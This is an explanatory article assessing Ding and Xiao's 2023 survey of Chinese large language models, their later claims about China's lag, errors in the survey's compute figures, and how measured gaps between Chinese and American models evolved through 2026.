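# Ding and Xiao's 2023 assessment of Chinese large language models

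## What did Ding and Xiao claim in 2023?

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, surveys 26 AI models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford University, published it in April 2023. Ding teaches political science at George Washington University and writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Xiao was then in the political science department at Columbia University. In June 2023, they and Helen Toner published an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess". Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and in 2023 she sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

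In their April GovAI report, Ding and Xiao judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" Western ones. But in their June Foreign Affairs essay with Toner, they said those models were years behind.

Both texts concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In the hearing published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described this training as filling in blanks. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count measures its size, not its quality. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and call the best result so far the state of the art.

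The frontier means the most capable models available anywhere at a given date. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in an American model and a Chinese model matching it. US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Developers of open-weight models, such as the later DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, publish the parameters so that others can run and modify the models. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

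OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring Congress was debating what to do about it. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency for AI work above a certain scale of capability, along with safety standards and independent audits (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). CBS News reported that senators of both parties broadly agreed that AI needed regulation but did not settle how to regulate it. Altman also warned at the hearing that rules could slow American industry and let China move faster, and the Foreign Affairs essay was a reply to that warning.

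### Four statements, April to September

Ding and Xiao were writing the GovAI report in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Chinese search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot. They based "not far behind" on model size and performance on Western benchmarks. Under the scaling laws, a model's performance improves predictably as it grows, so parameter count can serve as a rough proxy for performance, and Chinese labs had built models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. On benchmarks, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had taken the top score on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests. Ding and Xiao qualified both measures, noting that comparison across languages is difficult and that DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown that training data may matter as much as size. They did not quantify the gap or make a forecast.

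The milder verdict is more striking because Ding was already known as a sceptic of Chinese AI. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) had introduced him to *Fortune* readers as someone who thought China's prowess was exaggerated.

In the Foreign Affairs essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that Chinese AI researchers had told them Chinese LLMs were at least two or three years behind the American state of the art. They themselves concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". Much of their evidence concerned hype. WuDao 2.0, released in 2021 by the government-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had an enormous parameter count because it pooled several models, as Ding and Xiao had already pointed out in April. The new evidence was that Baidu had shown only prerecorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, and that early users found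 the chatbot stumbled on basic maths and translation.

Ding gave a third account the same month in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. Ding agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Chinese models were "maybe a year behind" rather than five or ten, then gave a somewhat longer figure. Chinese labs, Ding said, had needed about one and a half to two years after GPT-3 to release models that matched it on benchmarks.

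On 19 September, Ding testified before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) quoted the "years, not months" sentence and listed causes of the gap, including censorship and shortages of chips and high-quality Chinese-language text. He told the senators that the US lead in AI capabilities "should endure". In his oral statement, he added that ChatGPT still beat its Chinese counterparts on leaderboards that used Chinese-language prompts (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence). That is better evidence of a lag than a poor product launch, since prompts in Chinese should have favoured the Chinese models.

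| | Ding and Xiao, GovAI report, April | Toner, Xiao and Ding, Foreign Affairs essay, June | Ding, *Asterisk* interview, June | Ding, Senate testimony, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Top models "not far behind" the West | At least two or three years behind, in Chinese researchers' view; "years, not months" | GPT-3 matched after one and a half to two years | "Years, not months"; US lead "should endure" |
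| Chips | Most models trained on Nvidia chips; too little compute held some back | Chinese chips several generations behind; many labs rely on American ones | Huawei's PanGu named as a model trained on Chinese chips | Same as the essay |
| Software frameworks | Dependence on foreign frameworks, which spurs work on domestic ones | No specific claim | "Vast majority" of researchers use American frameworks | No claim |
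| Research | No general claim of dependence | Heavy reliance on reworking research from abroad | No Chinese equivalent found of a key OpenAI training method | Reliance on Western labs to open new paradigms |

The table separates two kinds of dependence. In April, Ding and Xiao documented that Chinese labs relied on foreign hardware and foreign frameworks, the software libraries engineers use to build and train models. The developers of only 3 of the 26 models they studied explicitly said they had trained without chips from the American company Nvidia. The broader thesis, that Chinese labs depend on foreign *ideas* and would slow down if foreign research did, comes from the essay. The essay supports this thesis with examples and a comparison to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, but it does not count how many techniques in the Chinese models came from abroad.

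### Can the statements be reconciled?

The claims differ mostly because they measure different things. "Not far behind" compares models up to 2022 with a Western state of the art that did not yet include GPT-4. The interview figure is about matching GPT-3, which Chinese labs had already done. The essay's estimate of two or three years refers to the newest American models of mid-2023, which no Chinese lab had yet matched, so it was partly a guess about how long catching up would take.

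Even for GPT-3 alone, the release dates that Ding and Xiao collected give a different Chinese lag depending on whether models are compared by size or by training compute. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Huawei and its partners passed it in parameters eleven months later, in April 2021, with PanGu-α, but they trained that model with only about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. The server maker Inspur passed GPT-3 in training compute with Yuan 1.0 in October 2021, after seventeen months. The seventeen-month lag fits what Ding told *Asterisk*.

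Ding pointed out that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came mainly from InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to make a model's answers more helpful and less toxic, rather than from scale. He had seen nothing like it among the 26 models, though he said he might have missed something because the sample stopped in 2022. A lab could therefore match GPT-3 on published benchmarks and still be far from having a usable chatbot.

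Some disagreement between the estimates remains. Within a single month, Ding agreed with "maybe a year", offered one and a half to two years, and co-signed "at least two or three". The highest figure rests on the weakest published evidence, the opinions of an unstated number of unnamed researchers. These researchers may well have known more than anyone could learn from benchmarks, particularly about their own labs' unreleased work. But readers cannot check their opinions, and the GovAI report, which also drew on interviews at leading Chinese labs, had reached a milder conclusion. "Years, not months" is best read as an informed judgement about the frontier in mid-2023, not as a finding of the survey.

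### The argument about American regulation

Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that Congress could regulate from a position of strength, and that fear of China was no reason to leave AI unregulated. They were responding to Altman, the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who had all suggested, in different ways, that American restraint would give China an advantage. In September Ding said more bluntly that claims that US regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

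The policy case depends in large part on how far Chinese labs lag behind American ones. Suppose, for illustration, that new rules delayed American labs by six months. They would still be ahead if they had started with a two-year lead, but not with a three-month one. The forecast of an enduring lead matters too, because a law passed in 2023 would bind companies for years. Chinese dependence on American research separately supports the case. If Chinese labs advance mainly by following American ones, slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, so even a short lead would be fairly safe.

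Ding and Xiao's argument had two other premises, which did not concern the quality of Chinese models. They doubted that well-designed rules would slow American innovation, and they argued that Chinese developers already worked under heavier constraints than any that Congress was considering. Chinese rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" that their products generated, and an April draft would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data. But Ding told *Asterisk* in the same month that he expected the government to soften the draft, as it had softened earlier ones. He thought the lasting burden would be political censorship, which forces companies to police whatever a public chatbot might say.

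Another premise was that the industry itself wanted rules. The essay contrasted AI executives with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had used China to argue against breaking up his company. This premise has not held up well. By May 2025, Sam Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and describing the American lead as "not a huge amount of time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*).

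At the September hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked whether the United States could find itself at a disadvantage against an adversary that accepted no limits on its own use of AI. He observed that a state does not need the best model to bring AI into its decisions (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence). If he was right, a country two years behind could still gain from having fewer scruples. But his concern applies to limits on military and government use, and much less to the licensing and auditing of commercial models that Altman had proposed in May.

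Ding addressed the worry about speed later in that hearing, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the fastest spread of a technology was also the best. Ding conceded that regulation might slow adoption in the short term, but he expected safer and more trustworthy systems to spread further over a longer period, because a harmful technology can provoke a backlash. He gave no data on any regulated technology to support this.

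### The forecast that the lead would endure

Ding's forecast rested less on language models than on a distinction he had drawn in his academic work, between a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity for diffusion, meaning the spread of new technology through the whole economy. Ding sorted the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, into these two groups. On innovation China's average rank was 13.8, close to the American 11.9. On diffusion China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 29 in China against 159 in the United States. (In the *Asterisk* interview he had recalled the comparison as roughly 100 against 400.)

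These figures support a forecast about which economy will use AI more. They are of little use for predicting which country's labs will build the better model, and the two countries were nearly level on the innovation indicators. A senator who heard that the lead in "AI capabilities" should endure could easily have taken it as a prediction about models.

Read that way, the forecast specified no length of time, so it is hard to refute and not very informative. Lim's *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, considered it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two. In mid-2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* still placed Chinese labs behind the American frontier, but predicted that one of them would soon match Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

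Ding remains sceptical, but his argument now depends on AI adoption staying slow rather than on Chinese models being years behind. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he challenged the assumption that China would win at putting AI to use if its models drew close to American ones. He again pointed to slow diffusion. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. Ding granted that AI which speeds up its own development could break this pattern, but he expected companies and militaries to need time to reorganise around it even then.

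## What did the 26 models show?

The April 2023 verdict of "not far behind" was based on models that Chinese labs had already released, most of them described in papers, so readers can check it. Several entries in the survey are wrong, and some of the errors affect the answer to when a Chinese lab first matched GPT-3.

### The sample

Ding and Xiao set out to cover the most significant large models from Chinese labs, judged by parameter count and training compute. They did not claim the list was complete, and they gave no minimum size. For each model they recorded the developers, funding, data, compute, benchmark results, any discussion of ethics and the terms of access. They also interviewed researchers, some of whom had worked on the models, and read what people in China wrote about the models on WeChat, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and in the mainstream press.

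The sample of 26 models is more mixed than the report's title suggests. At least eleven work with images or video. One text model, ConSERT, has only 345 million parameters, and its developers trained it on a single chip in a few minutes. Some developers are foreign. Microsoft Research Asia built the image and video generator NÜWA with Peking University, and two Canadian institutions worked with Alibaba on AR-LDM, which illustrates stories.

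Only four of the 26 models are close counterparts of GPT-3, meaning text models with more than 100 billion parameters that use all of those parameters on every input. Any assessment of Chinese language models at GPT-3's scale therefore depends mainly on PanGu-α (Huawei and partners), Yuan 1.0 (Inspur), ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu and the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab) and GLM-130B (Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI).

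The last entry dates from 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sample includes PLATO-XL, a dialogue model from Baidu, but none of the chatbots that Chinese companies built in response to ChatGPT.

### Size

Chinese labs overtook GPT-3 most easily on parameter count, with 207 billion in PanGu-α and about 245 billion in Yuan 1.0. The largest counts came from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for any one input, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Even at their theoretical top speed, those chips could have performed only about a sixth of GPT-3's training operations in that time. Sun, Wang and colleagues wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) that they knew of no mixture-of-experts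 model that had outperformed an ordinary "dense" one.

People also misread WuDao 2.0's parameter count, which pooled several models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) put the release at 1.75 trillion parameters, and English-language coverage presented it as the largest language model ever trained. It included the language model CPM-2, the image generator CogView and two models that combined text with images, BriVL 2.0 and M6. The sizes that Ding and Xiao list for these four add up to only about 0.3 trillion parameters, and they found no paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion. They also warned that some of WuDao 2.0's results might be hard to compare with GPT-3's because testers worded their prompts differently.

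### Benchmarks

The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 topped the SuperGLUE tests in July 2021 with a score of 90.6%, against 89.8% for humans, according to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0*. The model had only 10 billion parameters, about a seventeenth as many as GPT-3, so its success weakens the argument that size is a good proxy for performance. Baidu's researchers obtained most of ERNIE 3.0's results by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of each task. GPT-3 had been remarkable because it could attempt a new task from a prompt alone, and a high SuperGLUE score is weak evidence of that ability.

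The developers of CogView, an image generator, translated captions so that they could compare it with OpenAI's DALL-E, a leading American system. Ding and Xiao report that CogView did better on blurred images, using a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG also improved on DALL-E, but neither result is evidence about language models.

Comparisons among the Chinese models also need care. Ding and Xiao list Yuan 1.0 as surpassing PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0, and *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) did report higher average scores on two Chinese question-answering tests. But ERNIE 3.0 was about 25 times smaller than Yuan 1.0, and the PanGu-α scores on one of the tests are identical to those *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) had published for a 13-billion-parameter version. Huawei's team ran benchmark tests only on the smaller versions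 of PanGu-α. For the full-size model, the team published samples of its writing and a measure of how well it predicted text.

GLM-130B offers better evidence about language, although Ding and Xiao did not use it in their discussion of performance. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared the model with GPT-3 in English. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GLM-130B scored 44.8% and GPT-3 43.9%, even though half of GLM-130B's training text was Chinese. GLM-130B also beat the much larger ERNIE 3.0 Titan on all twelve Chinese datasets they tested. It was released in August 2022, so a Chinese lab had matched GPT-3 on a broad English test 27 months after OpenAI announced it.

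By then American labs had newer models than GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues also compared GLM-130B with one of them, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from earlier in 2022, on 24 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. With no worked example in the prompt, GLM-130B scored 13.3 and PaLM 8.1. With one example, GLM-130B rose only to 14.9, while PaLM rose to 37.8. The team suspected that GLM-130B gained little from examples partly because its training had included instructions only in the no-example format. Although this is only one test, it suggests that "not far behind" fairly described the gap with GPT-3 but understated the gap with the best American models of 2022.

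### Chips

Nvidia supplied most of the hardware. Ding and Xiao's table and text together identify 17 models whose developers used Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most labs use for training. One of them, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, also ran on Huawei's Ascend 910 processors.

Three teams used only Chinese chips. Huawei trained PanGu-α on Ascend processors, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences used them for Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and audio. The third model, BaGuaLu, ran on a Sunway supercomputer with rather dated 14-nanometre processors. Ding and Xiao do not identify the chipmaker for six other models: CPM-2, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE-ViLG, CogVideo, AltDiffusion and ALM 1.0. Between 17 and 23 of the models therefore used Nvidia chips.

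Two of the four large text models, PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, were trained wholly or partly on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese hardware could therefore already handle training at this scale in 2021, but it took extra engineering. Baidu's team found that the chips were slow on small layers and on inputs of varying size. The engineers roughly doubled the training speed by redistributing the work and using 22% more chips, which suggests that their default set-up had suited the hardware poorly.

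### Training compute

Labs often state training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Ding and Xiao give 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days (about 3.2 × 10²³ operations) for GPT-3 and 796 (about 6.9 × 10²²) for PanGu-α.

There is a simple way to check such figures. For a dense model,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

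where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects it. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³, in line with the published figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations by the formula | Entry in Ding and Xiao's table |
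|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | Not listed |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 billion (Ding and Xiao's figure) | 0.2 | 5.0 × 10²² | 5.83 × 10²² |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 37.5 | 2.25 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245.7 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 2.65 × 10²³ | 4.10 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 3.12 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

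**PanGu-α.** Huawei trained PanGu-α on about 0.2 tokens per parameter, a hundredth of the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. GPT-3's ratio was also far below Chinchilla's, but PanGu-α was an extreme case. Huawei's team acknowledged that the model was "still under-trained", since its prediction error was still falling when training ended.

Ding and Xiao took the early stop as evidence that limited compute had held the model back. They cited a similar case at Alibaba, which cut training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. A shortage is plausible, but Huawei's priorities also played a part, since the team moved half of its 2,048 chips to other experiments midway through training.

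The figure of 40 billion tokens is uncertain. The training schedule in the PanGu-α paper lists 260,000 steps, or about 409 billion tokens if Huawei completed them all. In that case, the model was trained on about two tokens per parameter and used more compute than GPT-3. Inspur's researchers also assumed roughly 40 billion tokens when they calculated PanGu-α's compute, but the discrepancy between 40 billion and 409 billion remains unexplained.

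The table's training compute entry for ERNIE 3.0 is about ten thousand times too low. At top speed, Baidu's 384 V100 chips would have performed the listed number of operations in less than a minute.

For **ERNIE 3.0 Titan**, Ding and Xiao give 4.2 × 10²² training operations in their table but 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days in their text, which is 3.14 × 10²³ operations, more than seven times as much. Baidu's researchers had estimated, as an example, that a model like GPT-3 would take 28 days to train on 2,048 V100 chips. Ding and Xiao misread this as an estimate for Titan, which gave them the larger number. Titan was still in training when Baidu's paper appeared, and its final compute is unknown.

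Ding and Xiao list GLM-130B's hardware as 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, but the developers used 96 servers with eight GPUs each, or 768 GPUs in total. The miscount explains the low entry for compute. Ding and Xiao's figures for several other models work out at about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per A100 per day. At that rate, 96 GPUs would perform 4.6 × 10²² operations in 60 days, and 768 would perform 3.7 × 10²³, which is reasonably close to the formula's result.

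**Yuan 1.0.** Inspur's researchers reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, which is 3.5 × 10²³ operations. Ding and Xiao seem to have copied the digits into their table without converting the units. A larger problem with the comparison to GPT-3 is that Yuan 1.0's figure includes repeated calculations and GPT-3's does not. Inspur's engineers had the computer repeat part of each calculation during training to save memory, and they counted the repeated work by using a factor of eight instead of six. With a factor of six for both models, Yuan 1.0 comes to about 3,070 petaFLOP/s-days, some 16% below GPT-3.

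These corrections change the date at which Chinese labs caught up with GPT-3 in training compute. Ding and Xiao cited Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan as the models that had matched or passed it. Yuan 1.0 falls short when compute is counted the same way for both models, and it is unclear from the paper whether Titan matched GPT-3. GLM-130B did match it, although Ding and Xiao's table puts it at about a seventh of GPT-3's compute. They were therefore right that a Chinese lab had matched GPT-3 by the end of 2022, but the first clear case came 27 months after GPT-3, not the 17 months that Yuan 1.0's release date implies. If Huawei did complete its full training schedule, PanGu-α had already passed GPT-3 after 11 months.

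### State-backed labs and ethics

Ding and Xiao also found that the Chinese government supported model development through three state-sponsored labs: BAAI in Beijing, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. These labs brought together money, computing power and researchers, and often built models themselves. Eleven of the 26 models on Ding and Xiao's list, including three of the four large text models, had at least one of these labs among their developers. The government also continued to give traditional research grants, and GLM-130B's developers credited both China's national science foundation and Zhipu.AI for support. State backing did not guarantee good work, and in 2022 BAAI faced a scandal over a 200-page literature review with more than ten plagiarised sections.

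Ding and Xiao challenged the Western impression that Chinese AI researchers ignored ethics. They found some discussion of ethics or governance in 12 of the 26 papers or announcements, mostly about bias, misuse and environmental harm, though its depth varied. Inspur's researchers showed that a prompt about patriarchy could lead Yuan 1.0 to write that women's social status depends on their fertility, and they concluded that the use of such models "needs to be regulated". They said little about environmental harm beyond noting that faster training saves energy and emissions. GLM-130B's developers went further and ran several tests for bias and toxic language on their model.

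The count of 12 refutes the claim that such discussion was absent. But Ding and Xiao did not count Western papers in the same way, so the figure can't be used to compare Chinese researchers' attention to ethics with that of their Western peers. There was also some evidence that developers acted on ethical concerns. When Ding and Xiao applied to use the four publicly accessible models and platforms in January 2023, the providers of Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B required applicants to state their background and intended use. BAAI's WuDao and Baidu's Wenxin platforms had no similar screening.

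## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models now?

In independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models that were four to eight months older. Some public leaderboards showed a much smaller gap. All of these figures are well below the two or three years that Chinese researchers suggested in 2023.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Researchers can measure the gap by counting the months until a Chinese model matches an American score, comparing each country's best score on one date, or running their own tests on unpublished tasks. These methods often produce conflicting results, even from the same data.

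The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, its researchers take the best Chinese score so far and count back to when the leading American model reached that level. They treat scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

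In December 2025 the top American model on the index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, and the top Chinese models scored about 145.3. This gap of less than 6% was larger than it sounds, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

Percentages are even harder to interpret on Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A model's rating there has meaning only in relation to other ratings:

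chance of winning a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400)).

Counterpoint Research, a consultancy, reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, led Arena's ranking for front-end coding with 1,679 points, compared with 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By the formula, the 48-point difference means users would prefer Kimi K3's answer about 57% of the time. The difference is about 3% of either score, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower that percentage without changing any votes.

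Stanford University's annual AI Index also reports gaps as percentages. The 2025 edition found that the top American model's lead on Arena had fallen from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The 2026 edition put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). These figures suggest that the best models are close, but the percentages can't be converted into months.

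Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the year before (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

| American model | Released | First Chinese match | Released | Lag in months | Basis |
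|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | GLM-130B | August 2022 | 27 | MMLU score and training compute |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | First Chinese model with a higher score | May 2024 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 5 | Epoch AI, within one point |
| o3 | April 2025 | None by December 2025 | | At least 8 | Epoch AI |

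Chinese labs matched GPT-4 in 14 months, about half the time they had needed for GPT-3. This is the most direct test of Toner, Xiao and Ding's estimate that China trailed by "years, not months", because GPT-4 was the leading American model when they wrote it. They were right that the gap exceeded a year, but the Chinese researchers' estimate of "at least two or three years" was too long. The exact month is uncertain because Epoch AI's score for GPT-4 has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points.

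In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which it had trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek, a lab owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November and the full R1 on 20 January 2025, according to DeepSeek's release list (2025).

DeepSeek presented R1 as level with o1. R1 scored 139.3 on the index in Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier, above o1-mini (136.6) but below the full o1 (142.7), which OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek had therefore reproduced a new kind of model within four months but had not matched the best one.

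Alibaba's Qwen models caught up with DeepSeek's during 2025. The first large Qwen3 model, released in April, scored the same as DeepSeek's R1. By July Alibaba had a version that scored 145.3, higher than Google's best model of that March. No Chinese lab clearly improved on that score for the rest of the year. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated it the most capable Chinese model but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from August. Over the same months the best American score rose from about 147 to 154, so the gap in points roughly quadrupled.

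### Independent tests of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1. CAISI (2026) tested the larger version, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results and ran the model on servers it controlled. Two of the benchmarks were not public, including PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

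CAISI combined the results with a statistical method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model's ability − task's difficulty))).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

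The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with models only two months old.

The individual tests help to explain the difference. On three school mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so those tests barely distinguished them. The gap was wide on both unpublished tests. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%.

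Developers may have tuned their models to well-known tests, which would raise their scores on published benchmarks. That can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of cybersecurity challenges, scoring an estimated 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.AI) released in June, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared Chinese and American models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found smaller lags than in its 2025 tests, when open-weight models trailed by six to ten months.

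| | Developer's own comparison | Closest American model overall | Closest American model on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about 2 months older | GPT-5, about 8 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding | GPT-5.2, 6 months older | Opus 4.6, 4 months older |

Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement. At its launch on 16 July 2026, it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, estimated that K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

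Other readers of the same results were less impressed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 was about as good as past Chinese progress would have predicted.

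The British and American institutes then tested K3 together, on cybersecurity only (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so on about 20.

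These are specialised tasks, and K3 may be closer to the frontier on others. But they are long and difficult, and a model can't do well on them by giving answers that please voters.

### Releases from August to November 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reports that it became the top Chinese model for text on Arena but ranked below several Anthropic models. In September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model that costs 60 cents per million output tokens at off-peak times. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests supported DeepSeek's claim of good performance for the price but did not show a clear lead in ability.

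The best evidence for near parity is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its index of general ability. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. But a high rank on this index doesn't guarantee a small gap on harder tasks. Kimi K3 ranked third on it in July, the same month it fell well short in the cybersecurity tests.

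Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and announced that it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes more mixed results in Alibaba's published charts. Qwen4-Max narrowly beat Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark, by 75.7 to 74.2. On another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

Some observers expect the gap to grow again. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

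### Open-weight and closed models

Chinese labs lead in open-weight models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the only open-weight models to score 50 or more on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one from outside China, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38 (Counterpoint Research). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected K3.1 Pro to take first place once Moonshot published its parameters. Moonshot has since published them (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

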